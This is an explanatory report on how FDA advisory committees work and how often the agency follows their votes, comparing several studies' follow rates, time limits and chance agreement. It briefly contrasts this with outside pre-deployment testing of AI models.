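# Non-binding expert review and how often decision-makers follow it, from FDA advisory committees to AI

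## What non-binding expert review is and how an FDA advisory committee works

On July 30, 2026, a panel of outside experts voted 10 to 3 that the trial results for RP1, an experimental melanoma treatment, were "evaluable and clinically meaningful". The panel was advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can be sold in the United States. Gardner (2026), in *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*, reported that the FDA had already rejected RP1 twice and that the agency's own scientists thought the company, Replimune, had not clearly shown that it worked. The FDA approved RP1 a week after the vote.

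The vote did not bind the FDA, which could have refused RP1 a third time. Replimune would then have had to wait for the results of another trial, due in late 2027, before applying again. The vote was an example of non-binding expert review, in which experts assess something before a decision and give their assessment to a decision-maker, a person or body legally free to decide otherwise. The reviewed party is the organisation whose product or conduct the experts assess, here Replimune. Such review is common in American government. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) describes similar panels at the agencies that set air quality standards, recommend vaccines and decide what federal health insurance covers.

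The RP1 case also included a binding review, which was the FDA's own. Replimune could not sell the treatment without the FDA's approval, but the FDA did not need the panel's approval to make its decision.

Mere consultation is at the other end, where an official collects views without asking anyone for an independent judgment. *§ 14.1 Scope* in the Code of Federal Regulations draws this line for the FDA. The agency is using an advisory committee when it asks the committee for advice on a specific matter in order to get an independent review. It is not using one when it gathers comments from everybody with an interest, or when a committee supplies information but no opinion. The distinction matters for counting how often officials take advice. The agency either acts on a committee's recommendation or does not, but no decision can agree or disagree with all of a few hundred conflicting public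 comments.

### The legal basis

In 1962 Congress required the FDA to establish that a drug was effective, as well as safe, before approving it. The agency did not have enough expertise on its staff to do this, so it turned to outside experts for the first time. Between 1966 and 1970, panels recruited through the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council reviewed more than 4,000 drug formulations that the FDA had approved on safety alone. The FDA used the panels' categorical verdicts on effectiveness to take ineffective drugs off the market. Daval and Kesselheim trace the present system to these reviews.

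Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the general law on advisory committees, in 1972. Committees had multiplied across the government since the Second World War, and Congress worried that many were wasteful and that some were steering policy improperly, often in industry's favour. The Act therefore mostly restrains how agencies use them. Under *§ 1008. Establishment and purpose of advisory committees* in the United States Code, agencies may use committees "solely for advisory functions" unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise. Under *§ 1009. Advisory committee procedures*, agencies must announce meetings in advance in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and let interested members of the public attend, speak or file statements, subject to reasonable rules.

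FDA regulations give the Commissioner, who heads the agency, "sole discretion" over the action to take on any matter a committee considers. This wording is from FindLaw's *§ 21.14.5 Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*, a copy of the rule current to January 2025.

When a drug contains no previously approved active ingredient, the FDA must either refer it to an advisory committee or summarize its reasons for not doing so. The agency gives those reasons to the company in its decision letter, which stays private if the drug is not approved. In a few narrow situations, such as before issuing regulations on compounding (the mixing of medicines by pharmacies), the FDA must consult a committee, but it does not have to follow the advice. Congress required committee review for most regulatory decisions about medical devices in a 1976 law, then repealed the requirement in 1990.

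### From the decision to convene to the decision on the drug

The director of the FDA division reviewing a product usually decides whether to hold an advisory committee meeting, according to the agency's guide to its committees. The regulations list priorities for referral, including drugs whose benefits only narrowly outweigh their risks and drugs that have caused major scientific or public controversy, but Daval and Kesselheim call the list "functionally nonbinding". An outsider can petition for a hearing, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lets the Commissioner refuse. In the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?*, Leah Rand, a research scientist who studies drug regulation, said that under the second Trump administration the FDA had cancelled nearly all its committee meetings and had convened ad hoc panels on favoured topics instead.

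The FDA has 33 advisory committees, including one for medical devices that is divided into 18 panels. An ordinary committee has nine standing members, including the chair, who serve terms of one to four years. Most committees also have a consumer representative and an industry representative. Anyone can nominate themselves or someone else. For a particular meeting, the agency can add temporary members, either patients or specialists in a field that the standing members do not cover. Consumer and patient representatives may vote only if they have the scientific or technical expertise and no disqualifying conflict of interest. An expert with a financial conflict needs a waiver, which the FDA must publish. From 2012 to 2018, fewer than 1 percent of advisers took part with one.

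The rules handle financial conflicts of interest best and do much less about an adviser who arrives with a settled opinion. In June 2026, Perrone (2026) reported that an FDA panel due to consider easing restrictions on several peptides would include experts who promote them. These peptides are unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The people who choose a panel's members have some influence over what it recommends. In September, the FDA (2026) sought scientific members and consumer representatives for every committee with current or expected vacancies.

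FDA staff write the questions for the committee and control its agenda. Under *§ 14.22 Meetings of an advisory committee* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the committee cannot meet unless a designated federal employee has approved the agenda and is present. The committee's written advice responds to the specific questions the Commissioner has put to it.

The wording of those questions varies considerably. The committee that reviewed Zohydro ER, a long-acting opioid, voted on whether the drug's efficacy, safety and balance of risk and benefit supported approval. For olaparib, a cancer drug, the FDA asked the committee to choose between accelerated approval, which lets a drug on to the market while a further trial continues, and waiting for that trial's results. The RP1 panel voted on the quality of the efficacy results, so counting its vote as advice to approve requires an inference, which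 is safe in this case but less clearly safe in others. About four in five drug committee meetings between 2010 and 2021 included a question that asked directly for a recommendation on the regulatory decision.

The FDA must announce a meeting at least 15 days ahead. Members get their briefing documents two to three weeks before the meeting, and the agency posts the same documents online at least 48 hours before. At the meeting, the company presents its evidence, agency staff present theirs, and the members ask questions.

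There is also a public hearing, usually an hour long, at which people who have signed up in advance speak for a few minutes each. Rand and colleagues analysed 1,481 of these testimonies from 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023. Patients and their relatives made up 48 percent of the speakers, and 99 percent of those with experience of the drug urged approval. Of the speakers from general public health organisations, 72 percent opposed it. Among all speakers, 43 percent disclosed a conflict of interest, and the true share may be higher because the FDA encourages disclosure but doesn't require it. For many patients, the conflict was that the company had paid for their plane ticket. Rand worries that the hearings miss patients who took the drug and decided that the side effects were not worth it.

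Then the members discuss the questions and vote. Since 2008 they have voted electronically and at the same time. Before that they raised their hands in turn, so the last to vote knew how the others had voted. A majority of the voting members present decides the matter, and any member may file a separate report with minority views. The committee sometimes closes part of a meeting to the public, and members may not reveal individual opinions or vote counts from the closed part.

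Not every meeting ends in a vote, and people who know the system disagree about whether it should. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, thought votes could be useful but that not every meeting needed one. But in 2024 interviews for the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 87 percent of 30 current and former members rated the importance of voting as five on a scale of one to five. The sample is small, and its members have an obvious stake in the answer. Still, without a vote, the agency can pick whichever remarks suit it from a long discussion, and outsiders have little to compare the decision with.

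After the committee meets, the FDA either approves the drug or sends the company a complete response letter, its notice that it will not approve the application in its present form. The median wait for approval after a favourable vote on a new drug was 75 days in 2010–2021, so the week that RP1 took was very quick. By the time of the decision, the public has the briefing documents, and the FDA must also publish the minutes and the transcript. Federal drug law requires the FDA to document its rationale for decisions on committee recommendations, but Daval and Kesselheim found that the agency does not routinely explain how it uses the advice. The FDA sometimes acknowledges the committee's view in the papers that accompany an approval, but it does not respond to the committee when it turns a drug down.

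### Features on which review systems differ

Other review systems take the same basic form but differ in their details. Six features most affect what advice can achieve and how much an outsider can learn by comparing that advice with the decision.

- Who decides. At the FDA a public agency rules on somebody else's product. In some other systems the reviewed party rules on its own.
- Who chooses the reviewers and the question. The FDA does both, which gives it some power over the advice before anyone has spoken.
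- Whether the advice is public. A decision-maker who ignores an open vote can expect to hear about it from doctors, reporters and Congress. Ignoring a confidential memo costs far less.
- Whether the advice ends in a yes or no. It is easy to check a decision against a vote. A report that sets out a dozen concerns leaves room for argument about whether the decision-maker heeded it.
- Whether the decision-maker must explain a departure. A duty to explain is a rule that anyone who departs from the advice must publish reasons. The FDA's duty to document its rationale falls short of that.
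- Whether anyone else can block the decision. An FDA committee has no veto over an approval it opposed, and no second agency has to countersign. A drug company, by contrast, cannot go ahead over the FDA's refusal.

Pre-deployment testing of artificial intelligence, the assessment of a model before its developer releases it to users, differs on nearly every point in that list. The developer is the reviewed party and usually also the decision-maker, as Replimune would be if it could decide for itself whether to sell RP1. An outside evaluator, which may be a government institute or an independent organisation, tests the model and reports its findings, and the developer then decides whether and how to release it. The developer often has a large say in who the evaluator is, what the evaluator may test and for how long, and how much of the result becomes public. Evaluators tend to report what a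 model can do and where its safeguards fail, and they seldom vote formally for or against release. Developers are rarely required to explain a departure from the findings, and whether a public authority could stop a release depends on the country.

### Follow rate, discordance and influence

The follow rate is the share of expert recommendations that the decision-maker adopts within a stated time. Discordance is a decision that differs from the recommendation, and its rate is one minus the follow rate. Daval and Kesselheim found that the FDA followed 88 percent of the votes its drug committees took on regulatory questions between 2010 and 2021.

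Whether a decision counts as following the advice can depend on the stated time. Suppose the FDA approves a drug fourteen months after a favourable vote. A researcher who stops counting at one year records disagreement, and one who stops at two years records agreement. The reverse can happen with negative advice, meaning a recommendation not to approve, not to release, or to wait. If an agency holds off for a year and then approves, it has followed the advice by the one-year count but not by the two-year count.

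Influence is how much the advice changed what the decision-maker would otherwise have done. The follow rate can be high even when the advice has no influence. If the FDA has already decided to approve a drug and the committee then votes yes, the agency has followed the recommendation, but the recommendation has changed nothing. The advice appears to have changed the decision on RP1, since the FDA had refused it twice and agency scientists still objected when the panel met. But the panel was not the only source of pressure. *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug* (Gardner, 2026) credits physicians and patients along with the advisers for the reversal, and the FDA (2026) mentioned input from clinical experts and patient advocates when it announced the approval. The agency might have reversed itself without the ten votes, or it might have refused a third time, but RP1 counts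 as agreement in the follow rate either way.

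## How often the FDA follows its committees' votes

Audrey Zhang, then a medical student at New York University, found that the FDA agreed with its committees 78 percent of the time, according to BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* (2019). Zhang had often heard that the rate was "more than 90%". Most other researchers' counts fall between 85 and 88 percent, though one count of new drug decisions from 1997 to 2006 was 72 percent.

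The researchers studied different years and used different rules for which votes to include, how to treat unclear ones and how long to give the FDA to act. The time limit matters most, because changing it can make the FDA look either stricter or more lenient than its advisers on the same votes.

### The main counts

In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined the records of every FDA advisory committee meeting from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency departed from 83 of 376 recommendations, or 22 percent. The committees held 759 meetings in that period. Of these, 404 included a voting question and 376 entered the analysis, according to Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*. The committees considered a product's first approval at 271 of the 376 meetings, a supplemental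 indication (a further use for a product already on the market) at 78, and a safety action, such as a new warning on the label or a withdrawal, at 27. Most of the products were drugs, but the sample also included a few medical devices, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. Zhang and colleagues chose one voting question per meeting and gave the FDA a year to act on the answer.

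The same three researchers contributed to a later count, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which kept the one-year limit but covered only drugs. The FDA followed 75 of 88 recommendations, or 85 percent.

Daval, Teng and colleagues published the most detailed count in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023). They found that by November 30, 2022 the FDA had followed 262 of 298 committee votes, or 88 percent. They used the minutes of 409 drug committee meetings held between 2010 and 2021. Of these meetings, 219 included a vote on a new drug, while 82 had no vote on a regulatory action and covered matters such as trial design. They excluded ties, a few unusual kinds of votes, outcomes they could not classify and votes replaced by a later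 vote on the same drug. The FDA followed votes at nearly the same rate for first approvals (182 of 207), supplemental indications (51 of 57) and safety actions (23 of 26). The rate was lower for votes on withdrawing an accelerated approval (6 of 8).

Two consulting firms have also counted how often the FDA follows committee votes. McKinsey's *FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes*, by Ma, Singh and colleagues, started with 190 meetings on applications for new drugs from 2001 to 2010 and kept the 63 at which the committee voted directly for or against approval. The FDA approved 43 of the 49 drugs that the committees endorsed and two of the 14 that they opposed. 3D Communications, which helps companies prepare for committee meetings, found 86 percent agreement across 133 meetings on drugs, biologics and devices from 2017 to 2022, as reported in Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US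 FDA On Approval Decisions*. The FDA refused 12 products that committees had recommended and approved six that they had rejected.

| Count | Period | Votes compared | When the researchers fixed the outcome | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2001–2010 | 63, new drugs only | No stated limit | 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2008–2015 | 376, drugs and some devices | One year after the meeting | 78% |
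| Daval and colleagues | 2010–2021 | 298, drugs only | November 30, 2022 | 88% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 2017–2021 | 88, drugs only | One year after the meeting | 85% |
| 3D Communications, in Pink Sheet | 2017–2022 | 133, drugs, biologics and devices | The FDA's first action after the meeting | 86% |

The last three rows all cover 2017 to 2021, so they share many of the same votes, and their similar results confirm one another less than they appear to. Some of the agreement in every row would also occur by chance, because both the committees and the FDA favour most of the drugs they review.

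### Ties, partial agreement and safety votes

Chaudhry and colleagues counted three tied votes as departures, although no FDA decision could have agreed with a tie. Without those three, the FDA followed 75 of 85 recommendations, or 88 percent, the same share that Daval and colleagues found after excluding five ties. The FDA approved four of the products in those five votes.

Daval and colleagues' count of agreements misses some disagreement, because they treated a vote as positive if the committee supported the drug for any use and, for first approvals, could not systematically compare the uses the FDA allowed with those the committee had endorsed. For example, if a committee recommended a drug for all adults with a disease and the FDA approved it only for the sickest, they would count that as agreement.

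Reducing each meeting to one question can overstate how often the FDA departs from its committees' advice. Zhang told Brennan that the method misses the hesitation members sometimes express when they vote. If members vote yes despite serious doubts and the FDA refuses the drug because of those same doubts, the decision is counted as a departure.

In the McKinsey analysis, Ma and colleagues treated the committee's vote as a medical test for whether the FDA would approve a drug. Committees had endorsed 43 of the 45 drugs that the FDA approved, a sensitivity of 96 percent, and opposed 12 of the 18 that it did not approve, a specificity of 67 percent. The specificity is easy to misread because both figures are shares of the FDA's decisions, whereas a follow rate is a share of the committees' votes. The FDA overruled two of the 14 negative votes, not a third of them.

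The counts differ most on safety. In Zhang's sample the FDA departed from 13 of 27 safety recommendations, but in Daval's it departed from only three of 26. Part of the difference is probably because Zhang and colleagues recorded a departure if the FDA had not acted within a year, while Daval and colleagues gave it until November 2022. Both samples are also small, so coding a few cases differently could change the rates substantially. In both samples, the FDA usually departed by not taking a safety measure that the committee wanted (12 of 13 departures in Zhang's and all three in Daval's).

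Differences in how studies count safety votes also explain part of the apparent decline in disagreement between the FDA and its committees. Pink Sheet concluded that disagreement is becoming rarer by comparing 3D Communications' follow rate of 86 percent with Zhang's 78 percent. But 3D Communications counted only decisions on product applications. Removing the 27 safety meetings from Zhang's sample raises its follow rate to 80 percent, which eliminates about a quarter of the apparent increase. Daval and colleagues applied one set of rules to 12 years of votes and found no steady rise. The follow rate was lowest in 2014, when the FDA followed 19 of 26 votes.

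The older figures do not show a clear trend either. The study of 1997–2006 that Daval and colleagues cite found that the FDA departed from 28 percent of recommendations on new drugs. The McKinsey figure for 2001–2010 is 13 percent. The two periods share six years, so a change in the FDA's behaviour is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### One year or several

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the FDA was stricter than its committees, taking the more restrictive position in 75 percent of disagreements. Daval and colleagues concluded that the FDA was more inclined than its advisers to approve. Both conclusions can be right because the researchers stopped tracking the FDA's decisions at different points.

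Daval and colleagues measured the FDA's response to votes on new drugs twice, first a year after each vote and then on November 30, 2022. These are their full results for first approvals:

| Measured | Committee's vote | Votes | FDA approved | FDA had not approved | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | For approval | 149 | 127 | 22 | 85% |
| After one year | Against approval | 66 | 8 | 58 | 88% |
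| After one year | All | 215 | 135 | 80 | 86% |
| By November 30, 2022 | For approval | 147 | 142 | 5 | 97% |
| By November 30, 2022 | Against approval | 60 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| By November 30, 2022 | All | 207 | 162 | 45 | 88% |

The overall follow rate barely changes over time, but the direction of most disagreements reverses. After one year there were 30 disagreements, and in 22 of them (73 percent, very close to Zhang's figure) the FDA had not approved a drug that the committee supported. By November 2022 there were 25 disagreements, and in 20 of them the FDA had approved a drug that the committee opposed.

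The reversal happens because the FDA keeps approving drugs after the first year. Each late approval turns a departure into an agreement if the committee voted yes, and an agreement into a departure if it voted no.

The totals in the table fall from 215 to 207 because Daval and colleagues dropped eight votes from the later measurement. Each concerned a drug that went back to a committee for a second vote. Six of these drugs got a no and then a yes, two got a yes both times, and the FDA approved all eight. With those votes restored, the number of votes the FDA followed went from 185 to 184 out of 215. After the first year, it approved 17 more drugs that had received a yes, which added 17 to the votes followed, and 18 more that had received a no, which subtracted 18.

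A one-year limit is especially unsuited to negative votes. When the FDA approved a drug after a no vote, the median wait was 700 days, and in a quarter of cases it was more than four years. The November 2022 measurement is uneven, giving the FDA almost 13 years to respond to a vote from early 2010 but only about one year for a vote from late 2021. Some drugs with newer no votes had therefore had little time to be approved. The 67 percent follow rate for negative votes can only fall over time, unless the FDA brings more of these drugs back to a committee and the second vote replaces the first.

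Daval and colleagues also made a comparison that does not depend on a cut-off, following each new drug from the vote until the FDA approved it or the study ended. Among drugs still awaiting approval at any given point, those with a yes vote were about nine times as likely to be approved as those with a no vote (hazard ratio 9.4, 95 percent confidence interval 6.0 to 14.8). The committee's vote strongly predicted approval, even though a third of the drugs with a no vote that was never replaced by a later vote eventually reached the market.

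Late approvals were common in Zhang's sample too. The FDA withheld approval from 48 new products that committees had recommended, but Brennan reported that the agency later approved 29 of them. Counting those 29 as agreements would cut the overall rate of departures from 22 to 14 percent. For consistency, though, any products that the FDA approved more than a year after a negative vote would have to count as departures, which would raise the rate again.

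Another reason to be careful with Zhang's 75 percent is that committees vote yes much more often than no, which gives the FDA many more chances to be stricter than its committee than more lenient. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) gives a more useful figure, reporting that the FDA was more restrictive after 23 percent of favourable recommendations. Zhang's 62 restrictive departures therefore came from about 270 favourable recommendations. The FDA was more lenient after 21 of the remaining 106 or so unfavourable ones, or about 20 percent. Measured this way, the FDA was almost as likely to depart from a no as from a yes. Daval's one-year results are similar, with departures from 15 percent of positive votes and 12 percent of negative ones.

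The time limit does not explain why Zhang and colleagues found more disagreement overall. With a one-year limit in both studies, the FDA followed 79 percent of the votes on first approvals in Zhang's sample and 86 percent in Daval's. Zhang's sample included devices and the years 2008 and 2009, and the two teams differed in which committee questions they counted. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, as could a modest real increase in agreement after 2015.

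### New evidence after the vote

When the FDA approves a product long after a no vote, it is not necessarily overriding the committee. The committee judged the evidence available when it met, and the company may have finished another trial since then. Daval and colleagues make this point about their own results, noting that many of the approvals came years after the vote.

The FDA can follow a committee's advice and still approve a drug after a negative vote. One committee voted to defer a decision on pembrolizumab for a form of breast cancer until more trial results came in, which counts as a negative vote. The FDA waited for the results and then approved the new use. Anyone who checks only whether an approval followed a negative vote would count this as a departure from the advice. The FDA did go against its committees' advice when it approved two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib,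 before the results the committees wanted to see were available.

Daval and colleagues did not sort the late approvals by whether new evidence had arrived, so their table gives a rough range for how often the FDA overruled a no vote on the same evidence. If every approval within a year was an override and every later one rested on new evidence, the FDA overruled 8 of 66 negative votes, or 12 percent. If all 20 approvals in the later measurement were overrides, the figure is 33 percent. Even the lower figure could be too high, because new evidence can arrive within a year. In 2026 a committee voted 6 to 3 against camizestrant, AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug. The FDA then postponed its decision so it could review analyses the company filed after the vote, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca’s breast cancer drug after negative adcomm vote*. It approved the drug in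 September, as AJMC (2026) reported.

The FDA could resolve the ambiguity by asking the committee to vote again, but it seldom does. Of the 26 negative votes on new drugs that the FDA eventually approved, only six were followed by a second committee vote. In the other 20 cases, nobody outside the agency can know whether the advisers would have changed their minds.

A one-year time limit is better for judging how the FDA responded to the advice it received, because less will have changed in the meantime, but it treats a refusal that only delays a drug as a rejection of the advice. A limit of several years shows whether the drug eventually reached patients, but it mixes the FDA's response to its advisers with its response to later trials. The simplest rule is the one 3D Communications used, which records only the FDA's first action after the meeting. As the firm's co-founder, Jim DiBiasi, told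 Pink Sheet, this is a conservative way to count refusals, because a refusal after a yes vote remains a disagreement even if the FDA approves the product later. The rule can also overstate agreement with negative votes, because an immediate refusal counts as agreement even if the FDA later approves the product.

### Which recommendations the FDA departs from

The FDA goes against its committees most often when they are divided. Zhang and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with disagreement while holding the others constant. They found that the FDA was more likely to follow a committee's recommendation when the majority was larger, a pattern very unlikely to be due to chance (p<0.001). A follow rate doesn't show this because it counts a 7 to 6 vote the same as a 13 to 0 vote. Several of the departures in these counts were from fairly close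 votes. The FDA never approved volanesorsen, which a committee had backed 12 to 8, and it approved selinexor after a committee voted 8 to 5 against it.

Ma and colleagues found that stronger support also went with faster approval. Among drugs the FDA approved, the median wait was 140 days when at least two-thirds of the committee voted in favor, 191 days when between one-third and two-thirds did, and 699 days when support was lower. The last figure comes from at most two drugs, because the FDA approved only two in the sample after a negative vote.

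The FDA was more likely to depart from its committees' votes on safety actions than on first approvals or supplemental indications. Safety votes also don't fit the description of the FDA as the stricter party, since it usually left a product on the market without the measure its committee had recommended. In 73 of Zhang's 83 departures, the FDA did not act, either withholding an approval the committee favoured or not taking a safety action the committee wanted.

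Zhang and colleagues suggested that the FDA withheld these approvals because it can ask a company for more data and wait for the answer, while a committee has to vote that day with the data it has. The 29 late approvals fit this explanation well, since the FDA's refusals in those cases turned out to be delays. For the safety votes, Zhang suggested to BioWorld that the FDA may be protecting its credibility, because a new warning on a drug it has already approved could look like an admission of a mistake. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with the counts.

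Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant association between the FDA's disagreements with its committees and members' conflicts of interest, public speakers' statements, or coverage in three national newspapers during the six months before the meeting. They also found none for unmet medical need, which they judged by whether the product was for a rare disease or had used one of the FDA's special programmes. The results for conflicts and public speakers do not rule out an effect. A 2007 law had limited the number of advisers with conflicts, which left little variation to study, and the researchers thought they might have missed the effect of a recent increase in the number of public speakers.

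3D Communications' figures also show little difference by type of application. The FDA agreed with its committees on 88 percent of products under priority review, its faster track, and on 85 percent of those under standard review. These rates were close even though committees voted against a much larger share of the products under standard review. On the priority track, a yes vote followed by approval made up 71 percent of all cases, and a no vote followed by refusal made up 17 percent. On the standard track, the shares were 41 and 44 percent.

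Who sits on the committee can change its recommendation. About half of the voters in Chaudhry and colleagues' sample were temporary members whom the FDA had added for a particular meeting. The researchers worked out what the temporary and permanent members would each have recommended alone. The temporary members' majority matched the FDA's decision at 77 of 88 meetings and the permanent members' at 71, a difference that could be due to chance. At 18 meetings, though, only one group's majority matched the decision. In 9 of the 11 cases where the temporary members differed from the FDA, they favoured the drug. The permanent members' disagreements with the FDA were more evenly split between favouring and opposing the drug.

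### The 2025 count and the votes of 2026

The FDA went against its advisers in three of seven cases (43 percent) in 2025, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. The rate in 2020–2024 was 16 percent.

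Seven cases are too few to show that the FDA had changed its behaviour. Suppose that the chance of a departure was still 16 percent each time. The probability of three or more departures in seven is then

1 − 0.84⁷ − 7(0.16)(0.84⁶) − 21(0.16²)(0.84⁵) ≈ 0.09.

The three terms after the 1 are the chances of no departures, one departure and two departures, which are 30, 39 and 22 percent. That leaves about a 9 percent chance of three or more, so an agency that had not changed would have a year like 2025 about once in every 11 years that had seven votes each. If one of the three decisions had gone the other way, the result would have been unremarkable, because two or more departures would occur 31 percent of the time.

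The answer also depends on the normal rate. With Daval's 12 percent, the chance of three or more departures is about 4 percent. With Zhang's 22 percent, it is about 18 percent. Three departures in seven are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 10 to 82 percent (exact 95 percent confidence interval). The calculation also treats the seven decisions as unrelated, but the cancer drug committee considered four applications in a single session in May 2025. If decisions made close together tend to go the same way, unusual years will happen more often than the formula implies.

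The two approvals after negative votes stand out more than the total. 3D Communications found only six such approvals among 133 meetings in 2017–2022, and at that rate two or more in seven meetings would happen about 4 percent of the time. This is some evidence of a more permissive agency, but it is weaker than the percentage suggests, because people noticed the pattern only after the decisions were known, and a run of refusals after positive votes would have seemed just as striking.

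News reports allow a partial tally for 2026. In April the cancer drug committee voted 7 to 1, with one abstention, that the benefits of Truqap in a type of prostate cancer outweighed its risks (Targeted Oncology, 2026), and the FDA approved that use in June (FDA, 2026). The FDA also followed the favourable vote on RP1. By the usual way of counting, it went against the vote on camizestrant. *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (Rao, 2026) reports that on July 29 a committee voted 9 to 3 that a trial of deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for the heart disease that accompanies Duchenne muscular dystrophy, had not provided substantial evidence that it worked. The FDA refused to approve the therapy in November.

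The FDA followed three of the four votes. Its decision on Moderna's flu vaccine would make that four of five or three of five. *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel* (Alvarado, 2026) reported that the vaccine won every vote in June. Neither result would be strong evidence on whether 2025 was a turning point. The refusal of deramiocel is also a less clear case of agreement than the tally suggests. Committee members had worried that the trial's result depended on how the company handled data from a few patients. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reported that the FDA accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" when it refused the therapy. If the FDA believed this, it could have refused the therapy whatever the committee had said.

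## Whether agreement shows that the advice had an effect

The FDA might have refused deramiocel without the committee's vote, and the same doubt applies to every agreement counted. A follow rate of 88 percent could come from an agency that defers to its advisers or from one that would have made the same decisions without them.

### Explanations for a high follow rate

Daval and colleagues suggest three explanations for the agreement. The committees may often convince the FDA, their members may be good at predicting what it would have done anyway, or the agency may organise meetings in a way that favours the decision it wants. A fourth possibility is that the committees and the agency read the same trial results and usually draw the same conclusion.

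Under the first explanation, the advice has influence. A committee might point out a problem that FDA staff missed, or give more weight to a side effect than they did. The advice can also change a decision without changing anyone's mind, if an official follows the vote to avoid trouble. Daval and Kesselheim quote Jason Schwartz, a Yale professor and one of Zhang's co-authors, who observed that departures from committee advice are so rare that they always attract extra scrutiny, often with allegations of political interference.

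If the FDA and a committee agree because they read the same evidence, the committee's advice may have had no effect. They could even agree because the FDA influenced the committee, since much of what members hear comes from the agency. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) scored what presenters said to committees and found that FDA speakers tended to give more relevant information than the company's speakers did.

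Prediction is harder to test, since members don't record what they expect the FDA to do. They receive the agency's briefing documents weeks before the meeting, so they often have a good idea of what its staff think. But this would raise the follow rate only if members let their forecasts affect their votes, perhaps out of respect for the staff's judgment.

The FDA has several ways to arrange a favourable vote, because it picks the members, writes the questions and sets the date. Daval and colleagues thought differences in how the agency words its questions could have affected votes. Canen and Iaryczower found that members were about 26 percentage points more likely to vote yes on a policy proposal from FDA staff than on other questions, after adjusting for several features of the members and the questions. This may mean that members trust the FDA, or only that its proposals are less controversial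 than new drugs.

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA whom Daval and Kesselheim cite, noted that the agency often seems to call a committee when a case is scientifically or politically difficult. Two groups of experts who study a difficult case separately should disagree fairly often, which counts against the idea that agreement comes easily.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

Daval and colleagues compared 207 committee votes on new drugs with the FDA's position in November 2022. Committees voted yes in 147 of them, so an agency that ignored every vote and approved every drug would still have agreed with 71 percent of the votes. The FDA agreed with 88 percent, only 17 points more.

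The FDA did not approve everything, so a fairer comparison is with an agency that approved as many drugs as the FDA did but paid no attention to the votes. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two judges, makes this comparison. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreements and pₑ is the share that would occur by chance if each side kept its own approval rate but their verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is 0 when the two sides agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree.

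The committees and the FDA both favoured 142 drugs and both opposed 40, so

pₒ = (142 + 40) / 207 = 0.879

The committees favoured 147 drugs and opposed 60, while the FDA approved 162 and did not approve 45. Chance agreement is the probability that two unrelated verdicts are both favourable plus the probability that both are unfavourable:

pₑ = (147/207 × 162/207) + (60/207 × 45/207) = 0.556 + 0.063 = 0.619

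This gives

κ = (0.879 − 0.619) / (1 − 0.619) = 0.68

One year after each vote, observed agreement was 185 of 215, or 0.860, and chance agreement was 0.549, which gives a kappa of 0.69. At both points the FDA and its committees were about two-thirds of the way from chance to complete agreement. In November 2022 the highest possible kappa was 0.81 rather than 1, because the FDA had approved 15 more drugs than the committees had endorsed.

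The most informative figures are the approval rates after each kind of vote. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 97 percent of the drugs with a yes vote and 33 percent of those with a no vote, a gap of 63 points. One year after the vote, the rates were 85 percent and 12 percent, a gap of 73 points. An agency that approved every drug would have a gap of zero, because both rates would be 100 percent, but its follow rate would still be 71 percent.

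The follow rate also changes with the mix of votes. Suppose the FDA kept approving 97 percent of drugs after a yes and 33 percent after a no. If committees voted yes 90 percent of the time, the follow rate would be 94 percent. If they voted yes half the time, it would be 82 percent. The FDA would be responding to votes in the same way in both cases, with the same gap between its approval rates after a yes and after a no.

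### Why a large gap can occur without any influence

The gap shows that the vote predicts the FDA's decision well, but not that it caused the decision, because the quality of the drug affects both the vote and the decision.

Suppose companies submit 1,000 applications, of which 700 are strong and 300 are weak. A committee judges each one and is right 90 percent of the time. The FDA also judges each one and is right 90 percent of the time, but it never learns how the committee voted. If their mistakes are unrelated, the results are:

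| | Committee votes yes | Committee votes no |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approves | 570 | 90 |
| FDA refuses | 90 | 250 |

In this hypothetical case, the committee has no influence on any decision, yet the figures are close to the real ones. The follow rate is 82 percent and kappa is 0.60. The FDA approves 86 percent of the drugs with a yes vote and 26 percent of those with a no vote, a gap of 60 points. If both sides were right 94 percent of the time, the follow rate would be 89 percent, slightly higher than Daval and colleagues found.

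The example probably overstates agreement in one respect. The FDA tends to send difficult cases to committees, and two groups working separately seem unlikely to each be right 94 percent of the time on those. But the FDA and its advisers do not work separately, and if the same trial result misleads both, they will agree more often than the example implies.

Based on the counts alone, the committees could have changed anywhere from none to all 182 of the decisions that matched their votes, assuming that advice never pushes the FDA in the opposite direction.

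### Larger majorities and faster approvals

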